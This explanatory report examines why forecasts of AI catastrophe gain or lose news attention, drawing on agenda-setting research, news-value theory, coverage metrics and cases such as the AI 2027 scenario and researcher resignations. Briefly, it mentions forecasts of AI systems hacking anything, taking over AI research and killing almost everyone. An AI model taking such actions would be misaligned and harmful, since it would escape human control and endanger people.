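# Why extraordinary AI forecasts gain or fail to gain news attention in different countries

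## What does it mean for an AI forecast to be salient in the news?

Researchers, company heads and campaigners have long forecast that artificial intelligence will soon transform society, or end it. Most of these forecasts stay in the news for only a day or two, but in September 2026 one set of warnings led American television news. Communication scholars have studied since the late 1960s why some subjects fill the news while others barely appear, and their work on news agendas, sources and national media systems helps explain the difference. The question also matters politically, because new laws are more likely to pass during a policy window, a limited period when a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide.

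An extraordinary forecast is a public prediction that AI will soon bring change far outside ordinary experience, such as mass job loss, human extinction or superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task). It may include a claim about what AI will be able to do, a date, and a probability of harm, but speakers often give one and leave the others vague.

The September 2026 warnings came from two researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and combined a capability prediction, an accusation and a probability. Jacob Coxon resigned and explained why in a series of posts. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026), he predicted, without a precise date, that AI models would "soon be superhuman systems that can hack anything". Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning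 that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (2026) reports that he also accused the companies of racing towards superintelligence. His best-known line, about gambling with lives, gives no odds, but his colleague Evan Hubinger did. Maxwell's *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) gives Hubinger's figure as 10% within ten years, while CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) puts it at more than 10%, with no date in the headline. Maxwell also reports that Hubinger considered current risks low and attached the figure to a future without proper safeguards, but neither headline mentions this.

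The meaning of a forecast like this depends heavily on its date. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly, comes to about 1% a year. Without a date, the same 10% could mean almost anything, and no one could ever show it to be wrong. A reader may also accept, without contradiction, that AI will soon break into any computer and still think extinction very unlikely.

A forecast's content does not determine how much news coverage it gets. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, pointed out that Coxon was repeating a warning that others had already given with far less effect. The warning had gained news salience, which is how prominent a subject is in the news, as measured by its share of coverage, its placement and how long it stays there.

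### Agenda-setting and the Chapel Hill study

Prominence matters because people seem to treat it as a sign of importance. The political scientist Bernard Cohen argued in 1963 that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is remarkably successful at telling them what to think about. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw tested this idea during the 1968 US presidential campaign and published the result in 1972.

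McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who had not yet decided how to vote, reasoning that they would be the most open to campaign coverage. Each voter named the issues that concerned them most, regardless of what the politicians were talking about. Over roughly the same weeks, McCombs and Shaw coded the political coverage in nine news sources that served the town, including local newspapers, the *New York Times*, newsmagazines and network evening newscasts, and separated major items from minor ones by length and placement. They sorted the voters' answers and the news items into the same few issues, such as foreign policy and law and order. The correlation between the emphasis on these issues in major news items and among voters was +0.967, where +1 is a perfect match.

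McCombs and Shaw called the process by which prominence in the news affects which issues people think are important agenda-setting. They argued that readers learn how much weight to give an issue from the amount of information in a story and from its position. No editor has to intend this effect. McCombs later described the media agenda as the result of countless daily decisions by many journalists about the news of the moment.

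The famous correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on a handful of issues in one town at one time. It also compares voters as a group with the news as a whole, so it cannot show that any one voter changed their mind. It cannot show that the news influenced voters either, since journalists might have been covering what already worried people, or both might have been responding to events. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder raised this problem in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982) and ran experiments to address it. Replications elsewhere also gave lower correlations. McCombs cites +0.39 in Japan and +0.43 in Argentina, though the Argentine figure rose to +0.80.

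Still, the agenda-setting effect has held up better than most from that period. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) reviewed scores of studies in *Agenda-Setting Research* and called the evidence mixed but on the whole supportive, especially for issues that do not touch most people's daily lives, such as foreign policy. Human extinction through AI is surely such an issue, since nobody can check it against personal experience. Even on a subject people can observe for themselves, news coverage and public concern may move together while the facts go the other way. They report that the share of Texans naming crime as the country's most important problem rose from 2% to more than a third between 1992 and 1994, while crime rates were falling. Over two and a half years, public concern correlated with the pattern of crime coverage in Texas newspapers at +0.70.

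The effect also varies in strength between countries. Researchers who compared 16 nations linked its strength to economic development, media freedom, and people's age, education and politics, according to the University of Kansas' *Study shows how media's influence on public opinion varies by country* (2018).

The media, public and policy agendas are the issues that news outlets, citizens and governments respectively treat as important at a given time. *AIDS in the 1980s* (Rogers, Dearing and Chang, 1991) measured all three separately for a single issue over 91 months. It used news coverage for the media agenda, 110 national polls with 1,084 questions about AIDS put to some 150,000 people for the public agenda, and federal spending on AIDS research and education in each fiscal year for the policy agenda. Its diagram shows the media agenda influencing the public agenda, which influences the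 policy agenda, with real-world conditions and personal experience affecting all three. For AI, the corresponding evidence might be airtime, answers to the standard poll question about the country's most important problem, and bills or hearings. A forecast can lead the news for a week without changing the public or policy agenda.

### Counting coverage

The simplest measure of salience is the number of articles about a forecast, but it can mislead because countries differ so much in how much news they publish. In an invented example, outlets in country A publish 20,000 articles in one week, and 400 of them (2%) are about the forecast. Outlets in country B publish 5,000, and 150 of them (3%) are about it. The forecast is more salient in country B, even though country A has more than twice as many articles about it.

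Share can mislead too. Suppose the researcher searches only for English keywords and so misses 60 of country B's 150 articles. B's share drops to 1.8%, and the ranking reverses. Share also gives a front-page lead and a paragraph on page 19 equal weight. For this reason, McCombs and Shaw coded placement, and studies of television count airtime and note which story opened the broadcast. Search interest instead measures what the audience looked for.

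Researchers must also choose which outlets to count. Many studies use one newspaper, often the *New York Times*, to represent the whole press. Atkinson, Lovett and Baumgartner (2014), in *Measuring the Media Agenda*, tested this practice on 90 topics in 12 American outlets, with data going back as far as 1980. One prominent outlet was a fair proxy when an issue had sustained high coverage or sudden spikes. When coverage stayed low, as with food safety, it varied from outlet to outlet. Most extraordinary forecasts get little coverage most of the time, so a single newspaper's archive is adequate for studying a week like the one in September 2026 but a poor guide to the quiet months around it.

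Researchers who want to study more than one newspaper mostly rely on a few large databases. Media Cloud is an open archive of online news run by two American universities and a non-profit organisation. It holds more than 1.8 billion stories, and for any search it gives the daily number of matching stories and their percentage of all stories from the chosen outlets. *Media Cloud 2.0* (Bermejo, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) describes several gaps in the archive. Paywalls and blocked sites keep stories out, about 44% of the stories are in English, and the sources are concentrated in the United States. The archive contains Chinese and Japanese stories but does not properly support searches in logographic scripts, which seriously limits comparisons that include China or Japan. The number of stories has also declined since 2022 for reasons the team has not identified, so raw counts from 2021 and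 2026 are not comparable.

GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone, monitors online news worldwide. The ONS, Britain's statistics office, says it updates every fifteen minutes and translates live from 65 languages. Its basic timeline shows the percentage of all monitored coverage that contains a phrase, according to the GDELT Project's *GDELT DOC 2.0 API Debuts*. Bermejo and colleagues note that GDELT has problems with duplicates and misclassified items. The GDELT Project also announced that it was phasing out searches in languages other than English, after finding that 99.6% of queries were in English. A count of Korean or Turkish stories therefore depends on how the translation software renders a word like "superintelligence".

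Studies that use GDELT or Media Cloud can lose many articles between finding the links and reading the text. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used GDELT to find 1,218,058 links to English-language articles mentioning AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Keeping only outlets on Media Cloud's national list reduced these to 235,636, and keeping only outlets with a usable rating of political bias left 163,314. The researchers could read only 42,853 of those, about 26%, because of paywalls, sign-up pages and missing articles. Outlets behind paywalls may well cover AI differently from free ones, and if they do, the sample is skewed in a way that careful coding can't correct.

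Researchers usually measure television coverage with the Internet Archive's TV News Archive, which stores mainly American newscasts with their captions. GDELT's interface to the archive divides broadcasts into 15-second blocks and reports the share in which a phrase occurs. This share is close to a direct measure of airtime, but it misses pictures without words and most foreign broadcasters, and it does not measure audience size. *How the media is covering ChatGPT*, published in Columbia Journalism Review by researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center, used the archive and Media Cloud to follow coverage of ChatGPT through its first six months. Online coverage took off only in January and February 2023, about two months after the release. Television stations began near-daily stories at about the same time, but business channels, led by CNBC, carried much more than general cable news. A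 subject can therefore look very salient on television overall while most viewers rarely see it.

Google Trends measures searches rather than news stories. Google takes a sample of searches, divides those for a term by all searches in that place and period, and scales the result from 0 to 100. Terms with very few searches appear as 0. Google News Initiative's *Google Trends* explains that 100 marks the highest point on the graph, so two countries charted separately can both reach 100 even if one has ten times the interest of the other. Trends also leaves out people who ask a chatbot instead of searching, and Google warns against treating the figures as a poll. Search interest can still closely match news coverage. In the GDELT Project's *ChatGPT In News Coverage & Search*, the two curves for ChatGPT's first weeks are nearly identical, except for a peak in coverage on December 7 that does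 not appear in searches. This similarity does not show whether searches followed coverage or coverage followed searches.

### How long attention lasts

A peak says little about duration. One convenient way to describe the decline after a peak is a half-life, borrowed from radioactive decay. If s0 is the subject's share of coverage at its peak and h is the number of days in which that share halves, the share t days after the peak is

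s(t) = s0 × 2^(−t/h)

In a made-up example, an interview and a lawsuit each peak at 4% of news coverage. Coverage of the interview then halves every 2 days, and coverage of the lawsuit every 10. Ten days after the peak, the interview has 0.125% of coverage and the lawsuit has 2%. If editors and readers stop noticing a subject below 0.5%, they stop noticing the interview after 6 days and the lawsuit after 30. Doubling the interview's peak to 8% would keep it noticeable for only 2 more days. To last as long as the lawsuit, its coverage would have to decline more slowly, and a higher peak doesn't slow the decline.

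The formula can also be used to calculate a half-life from a fall in coverage. A subject whose share of coverage falls from 4% to 1% in six days has halved twice, so its half-life is three days. The calculation should first subtract routine AI coverage, because AI is now in the news every day and a forecast's measured share never falls to zero if the search term is just "AI".

Real coverage seldom declines this smoothly. Rogers and colleagues found that an issue usually stays on the news agenda for less than about a month, and that coverage tends to come in recurring waves, a pattern related to the "issue-attention cycle" that the economist Anthony Downs described. Each wave needs new information that lets journalists recast the old issue, so a half-life describes a single wave better than a whole issue.

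News coverage of AIDS shows that gaining attention is different from keeping it. The first scientific report appeared in June 1981, but major American coverage began only four years later. After 1985 the subject stayed in the news for years, partly because coverage moved among narrower topics such as civil rights, children with AIDS and biomedical research. A forecast that nobody can test for a decade is less likely to produce new topics like these. An extraordinary claim may give it a high s0, but h depends on later developments.

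### Attention and belief

A forecast can also be highly salient when people don't believe it. A newscast that mocks a forecast adds as much to its share of airtime as one that endorses it, and a viewer may search for "AI extinction" out of alarm or amusement. Cohen's distinction between what to think and what to think about suggests treating belief and salience separately. Polls can do this by asking one question about whether AI is an important problem and another about whether the forecast is likely to come true.

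*Agenda-Setting Effects and Attitude Strength* (Kiousis and McCombs, 2004) discusses a later revision of Cohen's line, which holds that news coverage may also shape how people think about a subject and what they want done. Journalists choose which features of a subject to stress, and audiences tend to pick up the same features. For an AI forecast, that could mean remembering the 10% and forgetting the condition about safeguards. News coverage has less influence on how people evaluate those features. In a study of the 1994 Taipei mayoral election that Weaver and colleagues review, voters' pictures of the candidates matched the qualities that newspapers emphasised, but whether voters liked those qualities depended more on party, age, education and ethnicity than on the news.

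Tone can even reverse the usual effect of more coverage. During Germany's 1990 election campaign, the tabloid *Bild* increased its coverage of problems in the former East Germany, but almost all of its stories were optimistic, and reading *Bild* was associated with less concern about those problems later on.

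## Why do most AI forecasts get little sustained coverage?

Editors reject far more stories than they run. They have to choose an AI forecast over other stories on the day it appears, and they will return to it only if there is something new to report. Well-known forecasts often get covered on the first day, but few produce any news afterwards.

### News values

Journalism scholars use the term *news values* for the qualities that make an event likely to become news. The most influential list comes from Galtung and Ruge's *The Structure of Foreign News* (1965). They compared the world to many radio stations broadcasting at once and asked which signals would make a listener stop turning the dial.

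Galtung and Ruge drew eight of their twelve factors from this picture and expected them to hold in any culture. An event is more likely to become news if it unfolds between one issue of a newspaper and the next (frequency), is large (threshold), has one clear meaning (unambiguity), comes from a familiar culture or affects the audience (meaningfulness), and fits what people already expect or want (consonance). Among familiar and expected events, rare or surprising ones have a better chance (unexpectedness). So do events whose subject is already in the news (continuity) and events of a kind the bulletin is short of (composition). Galtung and Ruge thought four more factors mattered at least in the north-western part of the world: whether the event involves elite nations, elite people or identifiable individuals, and whether it has bad consequences.

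A forecast of human extinction meets many of these conditions. Extinction would affect every reader, and no event could be larger or worse. Decades of films about murderous machines have made it easy to picture. The best-known forecasters mostly work in the United States, and some run famous companies, so the forecast involves an elite nation and often elite people. The first such forecast a reader sees is also unexpected. Continuity and composition depend on the day, since editors are more likely to run a forecast when AI is already a running story or when the bulletin has nothing else like it.

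Most AI forecasts get little sustained coverage mainly because they describe processes that take years, and only their publication fits between two issues of a newspaper. Galtung and Ruge call this factor frequency, and their example is a dam, which reporters ignore for years during construction and then cover when it is inaugurated. Scientists' claims about global warming had the same problem until the hot, dry American summer of 1988 gave reporters a current event to cover. Forecasts are also ambiguous, because a reader can take a 10% chance of catastrophe as a reason for panic or for calm. And they usually lack an identifiable individual, since a disaster that hasn't happened has no victim to interview and no scene to film. Galtung and Ruge point out that a single interview is enough for a story about a person, who is also easy to photograph, while a story about a social process takes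 many interviews.

Galtung and Ruge suggested giving an event one point for each of 12 news factors it has. A higher total makes coverage more likely, and strength in one factor can make up for weakness in another. As an illustration, they set the bar for coverage at 6 points, which an event can score in 924 different ways. An extinction forecast by a famous executive scores 6, with points for threshold, meaningfulness, consonance, an elite nation, elite people and bad consequences. A first warning also gets a point for unexpectedness, bringing it to 7. A later warning loses that point and just reaches the bar, but a later warning from unknown people scores 5 and falls short.

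This arithmetic treats every factor as equally important, which is doubtful. Galtung and Ruge studied 1,262 items about crises in the Congo, Cuba and Cyprus in four Norwegian newspapers, and acknowledged that they had not observed journalists at work. They expected a subject to remain news for some time after it first made headlines, even if much less was happening. Most AI forecasts do not follow this pattern, perhaps because the lack of a datable event outweighs several of the other factors combined.

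Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill tested the Norwegian list against British newspapers and replaced it in 2001 with ten values of their own. In *What is news?* (2016), they checked these values against 711 page-lead stories from ten British newspapers in November 2014. They found bad news in 442 of the stories (62%), surprise in 345 (49%) and entertainment in 332 (47%). Magnitude, the greatest strength of an extinction forecast, ranked seventh, in only 165 (23%). Harcup and O'Neill counted published stories and had no record of the ones editors rejected, so magnitude may be uncommon in the news simply because huge events are uncommon.

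Harcup and O'Neill later expanded their list of news values to fifteen. An extinction forecast has bad news, magnitude and relevance. It also has the power elite if a chief executive signs it, and celebrity if a film star does. A first warning has surprise, and a later one may count as a follow-up if AI is in the news that week. Exclusivity is rare, since campaigners tend to send an open letter to every newsroom at once. The forecast has no good news, little entertainment unless the reporter mocks it, and no audio-visuals beyond a headshot or a film still. Conflict and drama come from what people do, such as resigning, suing or chaining themselves to a gate, so a probability alone has neither. The news organisation's own agenda varies from outlet to outlet.

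That leaves shareability, or how likely a story is to spread on social media. Harcup and O'Neill looked at 25 of the most-shared British news stories on Facebook and Twitter in 2014. Entertainment was in 17 of them, bad news in 14 and the power elite in only 3. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a list of eminent signatories impresses editors more than it does social media users.

### Limited room

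A newsworthy story can still lose its place to a more newsworthy one. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued that public attention is a scarce resource for which problems compete in "public arenas", including the news media, and that each arena has a finite carrying capacity. An American network's half-hour evening newscast has about 22 minutes for news after advertisements, so a four-minute report on an AI letter leaves about 18 minutes for everything else.

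In their model, attention in one arena also increases attention in others. A legislative hearing gives newspapers a story, which encourages another committee to hold a hearing. Limited space, competition and the need for sustained drama counteract this growth, producing recurring waves like those that Rogers and colleagues found in news coverage. According to a summary by Geels and Penna, reproduced in *Celebrity status*, a few problems become celebrities, a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists keep them alive, and most stay at the margins. Before 2026, extinction through AI probably belonged in the middle group.

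The internet has loosened the limit but not removed it. In *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, Maratea found that blogs have more carrying capacity than traditional arenas and make it easier to put a claim before the public. But readers have not gained more time to match, and a long video that millions watch may get no airtime on any newscast.

AI forecasts also have to compete with other news about AI. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared 5,846 articles from 18 news sites over the six months before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. AI coverage increased greatly and the language of warning became more common, which is evidence against the idea that the press ignored AI risk. But Allaham and colleagues found that existential risk remains a small share of the AI harms that news stories report.

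Most AI coverage is about companies and their products. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, describes a 2018 study of British media in which nearly 60% of articles about AI concerned industry products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. In Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening*, the journalism professor Marisa Porto says of recent coverage that reporters move from one launch to the next without going back to ask whether the product worked. Reporters usually treat forecasts the same way, covering them once and moving on.

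Opinion pages can discuss forecasts without waiting for a news event. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) searched the opinion and debate sections of Swedish newspapers from 2000 to October 2023 and found 318 articles that mentioned AI, of which only 74 were really about it. From 2022 onwards, these articles put more emphasis on short-term risks, although the international campaign of 2023 was about long-term ones. The sample is small and comes from one country, but it suggests that a warning about the distant future can enlarge the debate about AI while most of the added coverage goes to nearer problems.

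### Five warnings from 2023 to 2025

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had signed. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

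In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario with specific dates in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one ending, kill almost everyone. In September Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that building superintelligence would kill everyone. In October the Future of Life Institute published a new statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it.

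Measurements of how much attention each forecast received are rough and come partly from the campaigners. Nerlich (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, searched the newspaper database Nexis on 8 June 2023 and found over 2,000 English-language articles since 2005 that paired AI with "existential risk", about 200 of them in British papers. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023) lists the outlets that covered its statement, and MIRI (2025) lists those that covered the book. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, reports the audience for its video about *AI 2027*.

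| Warning | Source | News hook | Competing news | Measured volume and duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute, researchers and technology leaders | Release of the letter, soon after GPT-4 came out | Nashville school shooting; Donald Trump's first indictment | Part of Nerlich's 2,000 articles, which cover 18 years |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety, heads of leading AI companies, Turing Award winners | Release of the statement | Deal in Congress over the US debt ceiling | Front page of the *New York Times* and ten other large outlets; a quotation in a European Union speech in September |
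| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI Futures Project | Release of the scenario | New US tariffs and falling share prices | Over 10 million views for one video; commentary on an update in November 2026 |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI | Publication day | Killing of the activist Charlie Kirk | Seventh on the *New York Times* non-fiction list; reviews in at least five outlets |
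| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute, scientists and celebrities | Release of the statement | US government shutdown, in its fourth week | Over 100,000 signatures, which measure support and not coverage |

These figures count different things, so they can't be used to rank the five, but they show that the news hook in every case was publication itself, which happens only once. MIRI (2025), for example, was already pointing readers to "some great coverage" of the launch on the day the book was released.

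Competing news explains less than it seems to. Nearly every week is busy, so it means little that all five warnings came out in busy weeks. The extinction statement also reached the front page while Congress was deciding whether the United States would default on its debts. A convincing test would compare warnings released in crowded weeks with similar ones released in quiet weeks.

The extinction statement probably won the widest news coverage of the five, though it had the least content. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) opened with "Top AI Scientists Warn" and a comparison with nuclear war, which gave editors elite people, magnitude and bad news in one line. The statement stayed in the news mostly because governments responded. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, answered it directly, a reporter asked the White House press secretary about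 it, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted it in full in her annual speech that September. This resembles the feedback between arenas that Hilgartner and Bosk described.

A book has a longer commercial life than a letter, with reviews, interviews and tours, but its coverage still depends on who feels accused. In *Not All Events Are Attended Equally*, Hoffman and Ocasio (2001) asked why *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book about pesticides, got substantial coverage in the trade journal *Chemical Week* while *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 forecast of economic collapse, got little. Carson wrote about harm that particular companies' products were already doing, whereas *The Limits to Growth* described a future that no single industry had to answer for. Yudkowsky and Soares name an industry, but the harm they predict is still to come, and MIRI says that journalists'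 reactions were often polarised between praise and dismissal.

### Jan Leike's resignation

The closest match for Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 came in May 2024, when Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team responsible for controlling superhuman AI, resigned and wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and the team's other leader, left the same week. Both were more senior than Coxon. Fortune (2026) counts the departures of that period as major developments that people in the field referred to for years.

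In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) puts Leike's post at 6 million views and Coxon's at 169 million after five days, about 28 times as many. Views count displays of a post on one platform, so this ratio is weak evidence of how much airtime or front-page coverage each received. Still, genre can't explain such a large gap, because both men were researchers who left a leading company and publicly accused it of neglecting safety.

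Leike's warning was poorly timed. According to The GDELT Project's *OpenAI Has Faded From Television News* (2024), the company had largely disappeared from television news by mid-April, a month before he left, so his warning had no running story to join. Three days after his posts, the actress Scarlett Johansson accused OpenAI of giving its assistant a voice very like hers. Her accusation gave broadcasters a celebrity, a recording to play and a hint of legal action. Leike had complained about the company's priorities without giving odds or a date, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, defused some of the conflict by agreeing that the company had more to do. Because there are only two cases and they differ in so many ways, nobody can say which difference mattered most.

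### Other explanations

There is little evidence that vague dates explain the lack of sustained coverage, though the explanation is plausible. The extinction statement had no date and made the front page, while *AI 2027* had a year in its title and relied heavily on a video for its mass audience. A date may help later, since its arrival, or a change to it, gives reporters a new event. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) was prompted by the AI Futures Project's November 2026 update to its timelines. One blog post is weak evidence, but an undated warning cannot produce this kind of follow-up.

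Experts certainly disagree about AI risk, but it is less clear that their disagreement reduces coverage. CJR's *Q&A* (2023) explains that the extinction statement was only 22 words long because its signatories did not necessarily agree on what the threat looked like or how to stop it. Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, responded to the pause letter by calling for attention to concrete, present harms. *More Was Possible*, Asterisk's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, notes that even within AI safety, plenty of researchers don't share MIRI's outlook. Disagreement makes a forecast more ambiguous, which Galtung and Ruge thought would hurt its chances of coverage, but it also supplies conflict, which Harcup and O'Neill list as a news value. It might produce lively coverage on the first day and then leave reporters with no agreed fact to build on, though that is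 a guess.

Warning fatigue is the idea that each new warning gets less attention because people have heard it before. By May 2023 Goudarzi was already describing the extinction statement as "yet another warning". Galtung and Ruge likewise expected anything that recurs at short, regular intervals to attract less notice. The closest data come from Kestin and Soares (2026), *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which surveyed 89 people before and after a talk about the book at Harvard. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, 20% lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. This may mean that familiar arguments lose their force, or only that experts had already made up their minds. The audience had chosen to attend, Soares co-wrote the book, and the survey measured opinions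 about risk, not editors' decisions about coverage.

Attention to actual warnings has risen and fallen rather than steadily declined. Nerlich found that interest in AI as an existential risk rose from around 2017, years after Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and others began issuing warnings. Fortune counted Coxon's resignation as at least the fifth notable departure or mass statement over safety since 2023, and it followed a July 2026 letter from more than 1,100 employees of AI companies. If audiences had simply tired of such warnings, the resignation would have been the least noticed of the series. By paddo's figures, the posts of three departing researchers drew 6 million views in 2024, about 1 million in February 2026 and 169 million that September. Audiences may tire of a warning repeated in the same form, but a new form or a new event may revive their interest.

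Wennerberg proposes a different problem with repetition, which is that the forecasters sound too calm. He argues that most people who believed in a substantial chance of extinction next year would be frantic, so measured prose and careful charts make readers doubt that the author means it. This is an essayist's conjecture, but researchers could test it by presenting the same forecast in different tones and asking people how sincere it seemed.

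The studies mostly find that journalists tend to accept claims about AI, though past hype might also have made them wary. Nielsen cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage of AI was largely positive and framed in economic terms, and he concludes that reporters often take claims about the technology at face value. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a more critical press. It reports on an analysis of the *New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil, whose coverage from 2020 to 2023 often reflected tension and uncertainty about AI's future. Neither finding shows that editors dropped extinction forecasts because earlier promises had failed.

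Some critics distrust the forecasters' motives. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry's most successful strategy* argues that talk of extinction serves companies by distracting from harms that AI already causes. These doubts clearly shape commentary, but there is little sign that they kept the warnings out of the news. Of the five, the extinction statement had the most commercially interested signatories, and it made the front page.

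The explanations with the best evidence are mundane. AI news follows announcements, most warnings come with no other news to report, and newsrooms seldom follow up on any story.

### Is restraint good judgement?

These forecasts may deserve little coverage. Charlie Warzel, who writes about technology for *The Atlantic*, told Straight Arrow News that a healthy press should focus on what is possible now rather than on hypotheticals. Unlike a claim that a hiring program discriminates against women, a forecast that a future system will kill everyone cannot be checked today. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that the public already gets a science-fiction version of AI that is far more dystopian than utopian. Nielsen also cites the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who argues that extinction stories divert attention from discrimination, inequality and the energy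 and water that AI consumes.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments in which 10,800 participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Reading about catastrophe did not make people care less about present harms. The experiments did not measure what newspapers choose to print, though. A front page has a fixed number of stories, so an extinction forecast could still push out an investigation of hiring software.

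A stronger reply is that newsrooms are inconsistent. They already publish a great deal of speculation about AI's future when it comes from a company launching a product, and they leave much of it unchallenged. An editor who runs a chief executive's promise of abundance but rejects a scientist's warning of disaster is still publishing speculation. Warzel himself thinks reporters have to ask about it when the leaders of AI companies say their products will put most people out of work.

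The size of the possible loss matters too. Newspapers cover the risk of a pandemic or a nuclear war before one happens, because coverage afterward is useless as a warning. But a large loss doesn't by itself justify repeated stories about the same probability when there is nothing new to report. Newspapers have the least reason to hold back when a forecast makes a claim that reporters could check. For example, *AI 2027* gave dates for what AI systems would be able to do, and a newspaper could compare them with events each year, whatever it thinks of the scenario's ending.

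## Does coverage of AI rise and fall in a cycle?

Most individual forecasts disappear from the news within days, but AI as a whole has stayed in the news for years. Researchers describe how attention to such a subject rises and falls in three main ways: Downs's issue-attention cycle, the media storm and the technology hype cycle. These lead to different predictions about what happens to attention after a peak.

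### Downs's five stages

Anthony Downs (1972) argues in *Up and Down with Ecology* that the public's sense of a domestic "crisis" usually has less to do with real conditions than with a regular cycle of rising interest and then boredom. When he was writing, Americans had recently become very concerned about the environment, and their attitudes had changed much faster than the environment itself.

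The sequence has five stages. In the pre-problem stage, conditions are bad, often worse than when the public later notices them, but only some experts and interest groups are alarmed. Dramatic events then lead to alarmed discovery, which in the United States comes with euphoric confidence that the country can solve the problem quickly. In the third stage, people realise that a solution would cost a great deal and require sacrifices, partly because many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. Cars cause traffic jams and smog, for example, but millions of people want to keep buying them. In the fourth stage, interest gradually declines as some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and others get bored. By then another issue is usually entering alarmed discovery. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets little attention, with occasional revivals.

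Downs expected an issue to keep a higher average level of attention and effort after the alarm than before it, because agencies and programmes created during the alarm usually survive. Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested this with 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Almost every policy area had at least one clear peak decade. In the areas where they could compare the periods before and after the peak, activity was on average 66% higher afterwards. Some areas peaked more than once. Natural resources was busy in the 1930s, quiet in the 1950s and busiest of all in the 1970s. The test is indirect, since a government can reorganise an agency without any news coverage, and data grouped by decade can't show a surge that lasts a few months.

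Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if it met three conditions to some degree: a minority suffers from it much more than most people do, it comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not exciting in itself, or no longer is. For instance, when television stopped showing riots in American cities every night, public interest in the problems behind them dropped sharply.

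AI easily meets the condition about benefits, since its makers profit from it and many people like using it. Whether a minority suffers most depends on the harm. AI fraud and discrimination hurt some people much more than others, mass job loss could hurt a majority, and extinction is a future risk that would kill everyone. AI probably fails the condition about excitement, because companies keep releasing systems that can do new things. Simonpoli (2023), in a student guide to Downs, notes that people worried about climate change can direct their anger at the fossil fuel industry, whereas racism has no such small group to blame. The public can likewise blame the handful of companies that build the most advanced AI without giving up anything itself. By Downs's own conditions, AI may therefore hold attention longer than most problems.

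The cycle still makes predictions about AI that researchers could check against a news archive.

| Stage | What AI coverage would look like | What would count against the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-problem | Researchers and specialist outlets discuss the risks; general newsrooms mostly ignore them | Heavy general coverage of the risks before any dramatic event |
| Alarmed discovery | A release or accident brings a jump in coverage, with warnings and confident promises of a fix | A jump without alarm, or alarm without any confidence |
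| Realising the cost | More stories about what limits on AI would cost in growth, jobs, convenience or military strength | Coverage falls before anyone discusses these costs |
| Decline | AI's share of the news falls for many months while the risks remain | The share holds steady or grows for years |
| Post-problem | Occasional revivals, with average coverage above its original level | A return to the original level |

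Downs made his model hard to refute by letting the stages vary in length and letting interest revive. A defender can call any fall in coverage the fourth stage and any rise a revival. A fair test would require choosing the subject, the archive and the size of the expected decline in advance. For example, researchers could test whether AI's share of the news halves within two years of its peak. Even steady growth would not clearly refute the model, because Downs was describing attention that changes while conditions barely do, and AI has changed enormously since 2022.

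### Media storms

A media storm is much shorter than Downs's cycle. Amber Boydstun, Anne Hardy and Stefaan Walgrave define it as a sudden surge in coverage of one item that stays very high, in practice for at least a week. *When it Rains, it Pours* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2023) found that media storms in the US typically peak within a few days, decline gradually and last at least two weeks.

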